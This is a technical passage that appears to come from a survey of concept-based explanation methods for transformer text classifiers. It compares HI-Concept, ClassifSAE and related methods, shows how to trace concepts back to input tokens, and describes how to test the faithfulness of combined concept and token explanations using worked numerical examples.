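Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods on AG News, IMDB and two collections of tweets, one labelled for sentiment and the other for offensive language. The table gives their results for BERT with 20 concepts, averaged over the four datasets. The flip rate is the share of predicted labels that change when a concept is removed from texts in which it is active. Coherence is the average similarity between texts that activate the same concept, measured with Sentence-BERT, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They standardised it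 within each dataset, so 0 corresponds to an average pair of texts.

| Method | Recovered | Flip rate | Coherence | Texts in which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 99.5% | 2.48% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.63% | 0.25 | 37.6% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.66% | 0.18 | 39.2% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.04% | 0.31 | 20.4% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.86% | 0.45 | 9.5% |

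HI-Concept's concepts have three times the flip rate of ClassifSAE's, but the texts that share a ClassifSAE concept are much more alike. Each method does best on the measure its training favours, since HI-Concept's causality loss encourages large effects and ClassifSAE's penalty keeps concepts narrow.

The difference is partly due to how many texts activate each concept. HI-Concept's concepts are active in 34% of AG News texts on average, while each of the dataset's four classes makes up 25%. A concept this broad is likely to cover several topics, and removing it takes away much of the evidence for a label. ClassifSAE's concepts are active in about 10% of the texts, so they can match a topic within a class, such as cybersecurity within science and technology.

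Narrow concepts can also be redundant. If three of them support "sports", removing one may leave the label unchanged. Le Bail and colleagues tested larger removals on Pythia-1B, a language model they had fine-tuned on AG News. Accuracy fell steadily as they removed more of the ClassifSAE concepts associated with a class. The flip rate for single concepts therefore understates their combined effect.

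The average also hides large differences between datasets. HI-Concept's flip rate was 53.0% on AG News and 25.4% on tweet sentiment, compared with 14.3% and 10.1% for ClassifSAE. On offensive tweets, ClassifSAE had the higher rate, at 10.3% compared with 1.7% for HI-Concept. The four-dataset averages imply rates on IMDB of about 39% for HI-Concept and 5% for ClassifSAE. All the results come from a single random seed, so small differences are unreliable.

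ClassifSAE beats both ConceptSHAP and the ordinary sparse autoencoder on influence and coherence, so the two don't always conflict. In an ablation on Pythia-1B, the joint classifier mainly increased influence and the penalty mainly increased coherence. ClassifSAE seems the better starting point for explaining a single prediction, because a map of a concept's words is useful only if the concept is specific enough to name. HI-Concept is better suited to finding the few broad directions a decision depends on.

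### How depth and number change the result

Concepts generally become more abstract in later layers. In the image networks that Kim and colleagues studied, probes detected colours accurately in every layer, but their accuracy for objects improved towards the end. Yu and colleagues looked up the cluster containing the most important token in a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. At the input, the cluster consisted of positive and negative comparatives and superlatives. In the sixth layer, it consisted of negative adjectives and adverbs, and in the last layer, of [CLS] states from similar reviews.

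Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT on AG News. The ninth layer had one concept made up mostly of adjectives and another about government that mixed several classes. In the twelfth layer, each concept mostly matched one class. They recommend this layer for debugging because its concepts are the most coherent.

Concepts extracted from the last layer may reveal little more than the label. In the sentiment classifiers of Yu and colleagues, 78% of BERT's last-layer clusters and 95% of RoBERTa's each came almost entirely from reviews with a single label. The clusters are also closer together in the last layer. A classifier trained to assign BERT's hidden states to their clusters chose the right cluster 97% of the time in the fifth layer but only 68% in the last.

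Comparisons of impact across layers are less reliable. Zhao and colleagues report an average impact of about 0.150 in the third, sixth and ninth layers and 0.058 in the twelfth. But they extracted concepts from every token in the earlier layers, so removing a concept there can change many positions at once, while removing one in the twelfth changes only [CLS].

This difference may also explain why Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all predictions from every layer they tried, while Le Bail and colleagues recovered fewer from earlier layers. Le Bail and colleagues tested two language models that process text from left to right, and used only one token's state per text. In an early layer, a single token's state contains little information from the rest of the text.

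The best number of concepts depends on the number of labels and on the method. For BERT on AG News, which has four labels, Zhao and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 concepts. Five, close to the number of labels, had the highest impact, but ten recovered more predictions. With 50 or 100, the concept model failed to learn. COCKATIEL was less sensitive to the number of concepts. When Jourdan and colleagues compared its concepts with passages people had marked in beer reviews, the average F1 score was 45.5 with 10 concepts and 47.0 with 20.

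It is safer to extract slightly too many concepts than far too many, and surplus ones can be removed afterwards. Zhao and colleagues discard concepts with almost no impact. For a classifier of 50 animal species, Yeh and colleagues extracted 70 concepts and dropped one of any two whose vectors had a dot product above 0.95, leaving 53.

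## Tracing a concept back to input tokens

In BERT's last layer, a concept gets one score per text, computed from the final [CLS] state. A news article might score 0.5 for a sports concept, but the score doesn't show which words raised it. The [CLS] position doesn't correspond to any word, and twelve layers of attention have mixed information from the whole article into its vector. Two articles with no words in common could have nearly the same [CLS] state and the same score.

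One way to name a concept is to list the most frequent words in the texts that score highest for it, but these words come from texts other than the one being explained. The list can also include words such as "one" and "new", which are frequent in sports articles but have nothing to do with sport. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the HI-Concept paper, criticises earlier methods for relying on such lists. It instead uses a concept-to-token map, a set of token importance scores for one concept in one text, and ranks words by these scores to name the concept. For BERT on AG News, the top words of the most influential concept include "bush", "eu" and "china", but also "gt", which is probably left over from the HTML code for a greater-than sign.

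### From a class to a concept

HI-Concept computes the map with transformer attribution, the method that combines relevance, gradients and multiplication across layers. For a text $x$ and a concept with direction $c_i$, the procedure is:

1. Run the classifier and compute the concept score $p_i(x)$ from the final [CLS] state.
2. Run transformer attribution from this score instead of a class logit.
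3. Take the [CLS] row of the result, remove the special tokens and normalise the rest. This gives one score per token, $s_1(c_i),\dots,s_T(c_i)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each concept of interest.

The 2023 and 2024 papers describe the method without detailing step 2. Zhao and colleagues state only, in a 2023 appendix, that the mapping runs from the concept scores back to the tokens. The starting point can be derived from how transformer attribution treats a class.

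The version in Towhee, an open-source machine-learning library, takes the vector that sets the starting relevance, with a 1 for the chosen class, and also uses it to select the logit for the gradients. With a linear classification head, the logit of class $k$ is $w_k\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final [CLS] state and $w_k$ is the head's row for that class. The gradient of the logit with respect to $h$ is therefore $w_k$. For a concept score with the threshold $\beta$, the gradient is

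$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial h}=\begin{cases}c_i & \text{if } h\cdot c_i>\beta\\ 0 & \text{if } h\cdot c_i<\beta\end{cases}$$

A developer can trace a concept back to input tokens by replacing the classification head with a layer whose rows are the concept directions, applying the threshold and selecting a concept as if it were a class. The layers below do not change.

A small example shows why the map changes. Suppose the final state is $h=(0.6,\,0.8)$, to which "dream" contributed $(0.5,\,0.1)$ and "thursday" contributed $(0.1,\,0.7)$. Multiplying each contribution by the chosen row or direction gives the token scores:

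| Output to explain | Row or direction | "dream" | "thursday" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class logit | (2, 1) | 1.10 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| Concept A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Concept B | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.22 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The two words contributed the same vectors each time, but "dream" supports the class and lowers the score for concept B.

**The length of the state.** HI-Concept scales $h$ to length 1 before computing the concept score, which adds a complication. If the gradient takes this scaling into account, it becomes

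$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial h}=\frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(c_i-p_i\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\right)$$

for any score above the threshold. For concept A, this is (0.224, −0.168), and the scores change to 0.095 for "dream" and −0.095 for "thursday". They always sum to zero, because making $h$ longer doesn't change its direction. "Thursday" accounts for half of the concept score, yet a slightly larger contribution from it would turn the state away from the concept. Transformer attribution clips negative products, so this difference could decide whether a word appears in the map at all. To show how the words make up the concept score, it is better to treat the length as a constant, as CP-LRP does with the divisor in LayerNorm.

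**Blank maps.** If $h\cdot c_i$ is below the threshold, all the gradients are zero. Every product of gradient and relevance is then zero too, which leaves only the identity matrix in each layer:

$$C=I\cdot I\cdots I=I$$

The [CLS] row contains a 1 for [CLS] and a 0 for every word, so the map is blank once [CLS] is removed. Min-max scaling would then divide zero by zero, so a program should skip it and report the concept as absent.

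The threshold is a setting of the concept model. Zhao and colleagues used 0.1 for HI-Concept with ten concepts and 0.3 for ConceptSHAP, so a score of 0.2 would give a map under the first setting and a blank under the second. Because the map is normalised, it appears at full strength even when the score is just above the threshold. To find out which words bring a text closest to an absent concept, one can start the trace from $h\cdot c_i$ before the threshold is applied, provided the caption gives the score and the threshold.

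### Combining the maps of several concepts

A text usually contains more than one concept, so Zhao and colleagues also combine the maps into a single score per token. They take the three concepts with the highest scores, $\mathcal C_{\text{top}}$, and compute

$$I(x_t)=\sum_{c_i\in\mathcal C_{\text{top}}}p_i(x)\,s_t(c_i)$$

The factor $p_i(x)$ restores the strength of the concept, which normalising its map removed. Suppose a sports article has concept scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the maps for three of its words are as follows:

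| Token | Concept 1 (0.5) | Concept 2 (0.3) | Concept 3 (0.2) | $I(x_t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dream | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| game | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| thursday | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The score for "dream" is $0.5\times0.5+0.3\times0.1+0.2\times0.2=0.32$. "Game" ranks first because it has a high score in the strongest concept and the highest score in the third. "Thursday" scores slightly lower than "dream", almost entirely because of concept 2.

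Zhao and colleagues call $I(x_t)$ the impact score, but its weights measure how strongly each concept is present, which can differ from the concept's effect on the label. If removing each of the three concepts in turn changes the probability of "Sports" by 0.4, 0 and 0.1, using these changes as weights gives scores of 0.22 for "dream", 0.22 for "game" and 0.06 for "thursday". Concept 2 might be about dates, which appear in the article but don't affect the classifier's prediction, and the original formula would still give it a weight of 0.3.

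The formula also adds up evidence for different labels. The concept scores and the maps are never negative, so a word that evokes a concept typical of "World" gets a higher score even in an article that the classifier labels "Sports".

**When the concepts add nothing.** If a program uses the same class map $s_t$ for every concept, the formula becomes

$$I(x_t)=\sum_i p_i(x)\,s_t=s_t\sum_i p_i(x)$$

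The weights above sum to 1, so applying them to the class map (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) again. Weights that sum to 1.8 would multiply every score by 1.8 without changing the ranking. The explanation would list three concepts, but its token scores would come entirely from the class.

It is easy to produce the same map for every concept by accident. Attention rollout always does this because its maps don't depend on the output. The Towhee code explains the largest output when no output number is given, so a loop over concepts that omits the number would return the same map each time. The documentation makes this mistake more likely because it describes the number as the index of a layer. Comparing the maps of two unrelated concepts is a quick check, since they should not be identical.

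Zhao and colleagues show the top concept for an AG News article about a basketball quarter-final between the United States and Spain. The dataset labels the article "World", but BERT chose "Sports". The HI-Concept map highlights "dream team", "game" and the names of countries, while the ConceptSHAP map highlights "leads", "as expected" and "on thursday". The HI-Concept map looks more helpful for explaining why BERT disagreed with the dataset. However, the example shows plausibility more than faithfulness, because the article is about sport and any reader would expect the words that HI-Concept highlights.

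### Reading a concept from each token's state

If the concept comes from an intermediate layer, no backward pass is necessary. Every position then has its own hidden state $h_t$, and HI-Concept uses the concept score at each position directly as the token score:

$$s_t(c_i)=\text{TH}(h_t\cdot c_i,\;\beta)$$

where TH sets values below $\beta$ to zero. This is fast, and it shows where the layer stores the concept. It doesn't necessarily show which words the concept came from. In "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged", a concept for complaints could score highly at "plot" because attention copied information there from "dragged". To find the source, one can run transformer attribution from the score at "plot" and take the row for that position instead of the [CLS] row.

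Scores at single positions are also noisy. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of tokens inside and outside the passages or image regions that people had marked with a concept. For a Llama 3.2 model on pictures of materials, only about 40% of the marked tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the unmarked ones, even in the best layers. In a text marked for joy, a few tokens had extremely high scores, and many of the others looked no different from tokens outside the passage.

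The few extreme scores are more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators and explain them with a simplified attention head that both looks for a concept and writes it back. If $s_i$ is the concept score of token $i$, the head changes it to

$$s_i+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j(\gamma s_is_j)$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths of the two steps. A token with a high score attends more to other high-scoring tokens, and so gains more. Take ten tokens with one score of 1, one of 0.5 and eight of 0, and let $\gamma=\lambda=1$. After one step, the scores are about 1.29, 0.71 and 0.15. The gap between the top two has grown by 15%, and the gap below them by 12%. Over several layers the strongest tokens pull away from the rest, although Goldberg and colleagues also prove that the relative differences among the top tokens eventually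 shrink.

They then tested a rule that marks a concept as present if at least one token's score exceeds a threshold chosen on labelled texts. The table gives the F1 for this rule, the same Llama model's [CLS] score, and the average over all tokens.

| Text dataset | Average over tokens | [CLS] score | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
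| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Detection was best for most concepts when only the top 5% to 10% of marked tokens exceeded the threshold. The threshold made little difference for concepts from sparse autoencoders, probably because training these autoencoders already makes most scores zero.

Goldberg and colleagues tested Llama, an embedding model and an image encoder, so it is unclear whether the rule works as well for a fine-tuned BERT. [CLS] scores are also still useful for explaining a label, because a concept can be strong at one token but never reach the [CLS] state, in which case it can't affect the classifier's output.

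**A target for each text.** The strongest tokens can also serve as the starting point for a map. Goldberg and colleagues average the hidden states of the SuperActivators in a text:

$$\mu_c(x)=\frac{1}{|Z_c(x)|}\sum_{z\in Z_c(x)}z$$

where $Z_c(x)$ is the set of those states. An attribution method then explains how similar the text's token states are to $\mu_c(x)$ instead of to the general concept direction. With nine attribution methods on Llama, this matched or improved agreement with human marks on both PERSUADE and a set of photographs.

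The new target also did better in a test that inserted or deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured the similarity again. This second result is weaker evidence because the two kinds of map have different targets. Since $\mu_c(x)$ is an average of states from the same text, those states probably resemble it more than they resemble a general direction. The test also covered only texts with at least one SuperActivator, so it doesn't show what to do with texts that have none.

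### Occlusion and integrated gradients

Jourdan and colleagues trace COCKATIEL's concepts by occlusion, which removes part of the text and measures how far the concept score falls:

$$s_t(c_i)=p_i(x)-p_i(x_{\setminus t})$$

This is the leave-one-out score with a concept in place of the class. The removed part can be a word or a whole clause, which suits COCKATIEL because its concepts come from excerpts rather than single words. For a factorised concept, the directions in $W$ have to stay fixed while the program recomputes the concept scores for the shortened text, because otherwise the concept would change between the two measurements.

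Occlusion needs one forward pass for each part removed, and the same passes can be used for every concept. For a review with 12 tokens and 20 concepts, occlusion takes 12 passes plus the original one, while transformer attribution needs a separate backward pass for each of the 20 concepts. With 300 tokens and three concepts, transformer attribution takes less computation.

As with class scores, removing only one of two redundant words, such as "slow" and "dragged", can understate its effect because the other remains. Removing a whole clause avoids this if both words are in it.

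Thresholds also distort occlusion scores. With a threshold of 0.1, if removing a word lowers $h\cdot c_i$ from 0.14 to 0.09, the concept score falls from 0.14 to 0. The word's score is then 0.14 instead of 0.05, nearly three times as large. An occlusion map can also contain nonzero scores when the concept is absent. If removing "election" raises $h\cdot c_i$ from 0.09 to 0.12, the word gets a score of −0.12 because it was keeping $h\cdot c_i$ below the threshold.

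Le Bail and colleagues use integrated gradients to explain ClassifSAE's concepts. The method works as it does for a class, except that the output is the concept's entry $z_i$ in the sparse autoencoder. The token scores should then add up to the difference between the concept score for the text and for the baseline, so one can say that a word accounts for, say, 0.6 of a concept score of 2.

This sum depends on the concept score changing without jumps along the path from the baseline to the text. ClassifSAE keeps only the ten largest entries, so $z_i$ can jump from 0 to a positive number when it enters the top ten. If it enters at 0.8 and then rises to 1.0, the token scores add up to only 0.2, because the gradient is zero before the jump and undefined at the jump itself. HI-Concept's threshold causes a smaller error of the same kind. If a concept score rises from 0 to 0.5, integrated gradients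 miss the jump from 0 to 0.1 and account for only 0.4. Computing the map from the value before the cutoff avoids both errors, as long as the report gives that value.

### Words that evoke a concept and words that affect the label through it

A concept-to-token map shows which words made a concept present, but not whether the concept affected the label. The software library *Interpreto* (2025) has separate steps for interpreting a concept and for scoring its effect on the output. This separation is also useful for token maps.

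For a concept in the final [CLS] state, there is a simple relationship between the two. A word can affect the class logit $y_k$ through the concept only by changing one number, $p_i$. By the chain rule, the rate at which a small change in the token's embedding $e_t$ affects the logit along this route is

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\cdot\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial e_t}$$

The first factor is the same for every word in the text, so it can change the scale and sign of the map but not the ratios between words' scores. Suppose "plot" adds 0.4 to a plot concept and "story" adds 0.1, and the logit changes by −0.05 for each unit of the concept. The contributions to the logit are then −0.02 and −0.005, which are small and negative, but "plot" still counts four times as much as "story".

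In HI-Concept, $y_k$ has to be the logit that the rebuilding network produces from the concept scores, because BERT doesn't compute $p_i$ on the way to its own prediction. The 2023 appendix makes the starting point even less certain, because it takes the map's gradients from a path that seems to run through the concepts to this rebuilt prediction. If the gradients start at the class and pass through all the concepts together, they produce a class map that is the same for every concept. To get the effect of one concept, the program would have to block the others.

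Starting at the class has another drawback with transformer attribution. If the first factor is negative, all the gradients change sign, so clipping removes the words that evoked the concept and the map shows words that weakened it instead. It is safer to compute the concept's own map first and then multiply it by the factor.

At an intermediate layer, the concept has a separate score at each position, and each score can affect the label differently. Suppose a complaint concept scores 0.8 at "dragged" and 0.6 at "plot", and the logit for "positive" changes by −1.0 and −0.1 per unit of concept score at those positions. Multiplying each score by its rate of change gives contributions of −0.8 and −0.06, so nearly all of the concept's effect on the label comes from "dragged", even though the concept is almost as strong at "plot".

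**Concept relevance propagation.** Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP) in 2022 to find these contributions. The institute's *Concept Relevance Propagation* describes it as an extension of LRP that shows which concepts a network uses and where they are in the input. CRP starts at the class output and passes relevance back to the layer that contains the concept. There it keeps the relevance of one concept, sets the rest to zero and passes what remains back to the input.

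CRP usually treats a single unit of the network as a concept. To treat a direction in BERT's hidden states as a concept, the network first needs a layer that splits the state into concepts, such as a sparse autoencoder. If concept $i$ has the score $z_i=2$ and the direction $d_i$, and the classification head's weights for class $k$ give $w_k\cdot d_i=0.3$, the concept contributes $2\times0.3=0.6$ to the class's logit. CRP would then distribute this 0.6 over the input tokens. The autoencoder's reconstruction error has to remain as a separate term, or the contributions won't add up to the original logit.

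*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) uses both kinds of score on a network that predicts DNA activity in different cell types. A unit's activation is one number per input and shows what the unit detects. Its CRP score differs by cell type because it also reflects how the network uses the unit to predict activity in that cell type. Some DNA patterns are active in all cell types, so a unit can respond strongly to one without helping to tell the cell types apart. Similarly, a weekday concept in a news classifier might activate strongly without helping to tell the classes apart.

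*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents image classifiers in which the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the concept score and the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one example, the concept of yellow accounts for 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". The sums are exact because the layers have no bias terms, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, and the concepts are part of the computation. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT has none of these properties, so its maps can only approximate such sums.

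**Attention-weighted concept sensitivity.** Eggen and colleagues also measure an effect on the class rather than the presence of a concept. For a layer $\ell$, a class $k$ and a concept direction $v$, the score of token $i$ is

$$S_i=\left(\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(\ell,h)}_{\text{CLS},i}\right)\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_i^\ell}\cdot v$$

The second part is the rate at which the logit changes as the token's state moves towards the concept. A token unrelated to the concept can therefore have a high score, because the score measures how the logit would change if the token's state contained more of the concept.

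The attention weights are meant to keep the map selective in the later layers, where concept sensitivity evens out but attention from [CLS] concentrates on a few tokens.

The method can't produce a word map from the final layer. The classification head takes only the [CLS] state, so

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_i^{L}}=0\quad\text{for every token } i \text{ except [CLS]}$$

where $h_i^L$ is the state that leaves the last layer. Every word gets a score of zero, whatever its attention weight.

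One layer earlier, words can still influence the logit, mainly through [CLS]'s attention to them in the last layer. The gradient already includes this attention weight, and the formula multiplies by it again. If two words have the same value vector and receive weights of 0.6 and 0.2 from a single head, their gradients through the values differ by a factor of 3 and their final scores by a factor of 9. Maps from that layer therefore exaggerate the importance of the words [CLS] attends to most.

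The published maps are all for images. For zebras and the concept of stripes, deeper layers highlighted more of the relevant regions but also more of their surroundings. The results for dalmatians and the concept of dots were inconsistent. The dotted areas had positive scores in one picture, but some of them had negative scores in another picture at the same layer. Eggen and colleagues suggest that the concept direction may represent something that merely correlates with the examples, one of two explanations they give for a similar problem with huskies.

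### Scoring the tokens first

Yu and colleagues work in the opposite order in LACOAT, which treats clusters of hidden states as concepts. They look for the important tokens before they consider any concept:

1. Score the hidden states of a layer for the predicted class with integrated gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total.
3. Assign each remaining token's state to a cluster, using a classifier trained on the states that were clustered earlier.
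4. Show the words in that cluster as the concept behind the token.

Suppose the shares of the total in the film review are 0.45 for "superb", 0.20 for "acting", 0.15 for "dragged", 0.10 for "plot" and 0.10 for everything else. Step 2 keeps "superb" and "acting". Their clusters might contain positive adjectives and words about performances. A reader can use these words to see how the classifier represents "superb" in this context.

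Starting from tokens makes the concepts more likely to relate to the label, but it can miss some concepts. Complaints about pace wouldn't appear in this explanation, because "dragged" wasn't selected. A concept that depends a little on many words, such as an ironic tone, could be missing for the same reason. Starting from the [CLS] state can find such a concept, if the concept model has learned it.

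The token's score also can't be transferred to its cluster. The state at "superb" may contain information about praise, acting and the word's position in the sentence. Its score of 0.45 covers all of this, but LACOAT assigns the state to just one cluster. This assignment is less reliable in BERT's last layer, where the clusters are closer together.

In the last layer, [CLS] receives the entire attribution, so LACOAT selects only that token. The explanation is then a group of similar reviews, which can be informative but again doesn't identify a word in the input and usually conveys only the label.

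One solution is to use an earlier layer, where words still have scores of their own. Another is to trace the cluster itself back to the tokens, which requires a concept score for it. The obvious choice is the negative squared distance between the [CLS] state $h$ and the cluster's mean $\mu_A$. Its gradient is $2(\mu_A-h)$, which is zero when $h$ is exactly at the mean. The most typical member of a cluster would therefore get a blank map. Comparing the cluster with its nearest neighbour, $B$, avoids this:

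$$\lVert h-\mu_B\rVert^2-\lVert h-\mu_A\rVert^2=2(\mu_A-\mu_B)\cdot h+\text{constant}$$

The gradient of the right-hand side is $2(\mu_A-\mu_B)$ everywhere, so $\mu_A-\mu_B$ can serve as a concept direction for transformer attribution. The resulting map shows which words put the review in one cluster rather than the other.

### Which method to use

The choice of method depends mainly on where the concept comes from and whether the map should show the concept's presence or its effect. For concepts in BERT's final [CLS] state, transformer attribution is a practical default for long texts and occlusion for short ones. The table shows the compute needed for one text.

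| Purpose | Method | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the words behind a [CLS] concept in a long text | Transformer attribution from the concept score | One forward pass, then one gradient and one relevance pass per concept |
| Do the same for a short text, or for whole clauses | Occlusion | One forward pass per removed part, for all concepts together |
| Divide the concept score into parts that add up | Integrated gradients from the value before any cutoff | Typically 20 to 300 gradient steps per concept |
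| See where an intermediate layer stores a concept | Concept score of each token's state | One forward pass for all concepts |
| Decide whether a noisy concept is present | Strongest token scores | One forward pass, plus labelled texts to set the threshold |
| Measure how a class responds to a named concept at each token | Attention-weighted sensitivity, below the last layer | One forward and one backward pass per class, for all concepts |
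| Find the words that affect a class through one concept | Concept relevance propagation | One forward pass, one relevance pass to the concept layer and one more per concept |
| Find the concepts behind the most important words | LACOAT | Integrated gradients for the class, then one cluster lookup per selected token |

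## Testing a combined concept and token explanation

A combined explanation might read: "The classifier labelled this review negative because of a complaint about pace, which came from the words 'plot' and 'dragged'." This claims that the concept affected the label, that the two words evoked the concept, and that "complaint about pace" is the right name for that concept. Each claim can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test.

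| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The concept affects the class | Remove the concept from the real hidden state and measure the change in the logit | Changes of the same size in other directions |
| The highlighted tokens evoke the concept | Delete them and measure the fall in the concept score | Random tokens from the same text |
| The name fits | Have people use the name to sort unseen texts | Texts with the same label in which the concept is absent |

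### Removing the concept from the real state

HI-Concept's impact figures come from removing concepts in a state that its own network rebuilds, and Le Bail and colleagues also remove concepts from rebuilt states. To find out whether BERT itself relies on a concept, one has to change the [CLS] state that BERT computed. For a direction $c$ of length 1, this can be done with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot c-m)\,c$$

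where $m$ is the average of $h\cdot c$ over many texts. This lowers the concept to its usual level and leaves the rest of the state alone. With $h=(0.6,\,0.8)$, $c=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $m=0.2$, the new state is about $(-0.01,\,0.34)$. If the class row is $(2,1)$, the logit falls from 2.0 to 0.33. For a sparse autoencoder, one can subtract the concept's score times its direction from $h$, which preserves whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

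To test LACOAT, Yu and colleagues subtracted the mean of the most important cluster from RoBERTa's actual last-layer [CLS] state. They used random vectors of the same length as a control.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels changed | Labels changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
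| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

The clusters clearly have more effect than random vectors, but random vectors are a weak control. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 0.04, so a random vector barely overlaps with the directions the classifier uses.

Subtracting a cluster's mean also removes whatever all [CLS] states have in common. Suppose a text has the state (10, 2), where the 10 is common to all texts, and its cluster's mean is (10, 1.8). Subtraction leaves only (0, 0.2). If this happened to every text, the classifier would give nearly all of them the same label, and with two equally frequent labels, about half the predictions would change. The results for sentiment and toxic comments are close to that, but the MNLI result is not close to the roughly two thirds that should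 change there. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information for MNLI is spread over several concepts.

A fairer version would replace the cluster's mean $\mu_A$ with the mean of all texts, $\bar\mu$:

$$h'=h-\mu_A+\bar\mu$$

The test would also include subtracting other clusters with the same label, for comparison. Almost all of RoBERTa's last-layer sentiment clusters match a single label, so subtracting one may show only that the state contains the label.

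The average effect of a concept also depends on which texts the average includes. If a concept is active in 10% of texts and removing it changes 30% of their labels, the rate over the whole dataset is 3%. Le Bail and colleagues therefore report both averages. An explanation of a single review needs the effect on that review, which neither average gives.

### Deleting the highlighted tokens

For a set $R$ of highlighted tokens, the second test measures

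$$\Delta_R=p_i(x)-p_i(x_{\setminus R})$$

The deletion test for token scores can also test a combined explanation. It deletes the tokens that score highest for a concept and measures how far the concept score, rather than the class score, falls. It is best to use the concept score before any threshold is applied, and to compare the fall with that from deleting random sets of the same number of tokens. Recording the scores of other concepts shows whether the deletion weakened this concept in particular or damaged the text in general. If the token scores come from occlusion, deleting one word at a time only reproduces them, so the test has to delete several words together.

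Suppose a classifier labels "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged" negative, with a logit gap of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. Removing one concept from the real [CLS] state changes the gap to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40. Changes of the same size along other concept directions leave an average gap of 1.1, or a probability of 0.75, so the removed concept matters to the class.

Its map highlights "plot" and "dragged", and a researcher names it "complaint about pace". Deleting words gives these results:

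| Deleted words | Concept score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | |
| "plot" and "dragged" | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Random pairs, on average | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| "superb" and "but" | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The second claim fails, because deleting the highlighted words has less effect than deleting a random pair. The concept seems to respond to praise followed by "but", so its name is probably wrong too. A reader wouldn't suspect this from the map, since "plot" and "dragged" are words one expects in a complaint.

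### Checking the name on unseen texts

The concept's name should come from people who have seen neither the highlighted words nor the predicted label. One group reads unseen texts in which the concept is strong and names what the texts have in common. A second group receives only that name and a new set of texts, and decides which texts contain the concept.

All the texts in the second set should have the same predicted label. Otherwise, people can do well with the name "sports" just by recognising sports articles, even if the concept is about injuries. With 40 texts, half of them containing the concept, someone who guesses gets 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. People given a name that fits well should get many more than 26 right.

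The similarity measure that Le Bail and colleagues use can serve as a preliminary check without human judges. It first splits held-out texts into those with high and low activation. If the texts that activate a concept are no more alike than other texts, it will be hard to find a good name for the concept.

### What the HI-Concept study measured

Zhao and colleagues tested HI-Concept with 100 randomly chosen AG News texts and four annotators, all PhD students in AI-related areas. For each text, the annotators saw the words and BERT's predicted label, but no highlights, and chose up to three words that were "most CAUSAL" for the label. Each annotator answered 50 questions, giving two sets of answers per text. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41.

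Zhao and colleagues then computed the average impact score of all the words the annotators had chosen. It was 0.83 for HI-Concept and 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. They conclude that HI-Concept "selects the right (causal) tokens".

However, the study measures agreement with people, and Jacovi and Goldberg reject such agreement as evidence of faithfulness. The annotators could not observe how BERT reached its label, and if the label looked wrong, they were instructed to choose whatever could have produced it.

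**Whether 0.83 is possible.** The impact score adds up a token's scores in the maps of the three strongest concepts, each weighted by its concept score. The paper calls the token scores normalised but gives no formula. If each map sums to 1, the impact scores in a text add up to the sum of the weights:

$$\sum_t I(x_t)=\sum_{c_i\in\mathcal C_{\text{top}}}p_i(x)\sum_t s_t(c_i)=\sum_{c_i\in\mathcal C_{\text{top}}}p_i(x)$$

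If the weights also sum to 1, the average weight of $k$ chosen words is at most $1/k$. For an article about Google's share price, the two annotators chose four different words between them, so the average could not exceed 0.25. Over 100 texts, the impact scores would total at most 100. An average of 0.83 would require at most 120 chosen words across the study, with almost no score left for any other word. If Zhao and colleagues averaged within each text first, at least 66 texts would need exactly one chosen word. Neither scenario is believable, because annotators could choose up to three words each and agreed only moderately.

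Larger weights raise the limit somewhat. Each weight is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so three weights can sum to 3, but only if the three concepts point in the same direction. If the concepts are perpendicular, the weights sum to at most $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, so four words could average at most 0.43. The token scores were therefore almost certainly scaled in some other way, such as division by the maximum score.

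If the scores are instead scaled so that the top token in each map gets 1, an average of 0.83 is possible, but a method can reach it by giving every word a high score. For example, one method might give the chosen words an average of 0.83 and all other words 0.80, while another gives them 0.41 and 0.05. The first method would have the higher average for the chosen words, although the second is far better at distinguishing them from the rest. The study doesn't report an average for the words that nobody chose.

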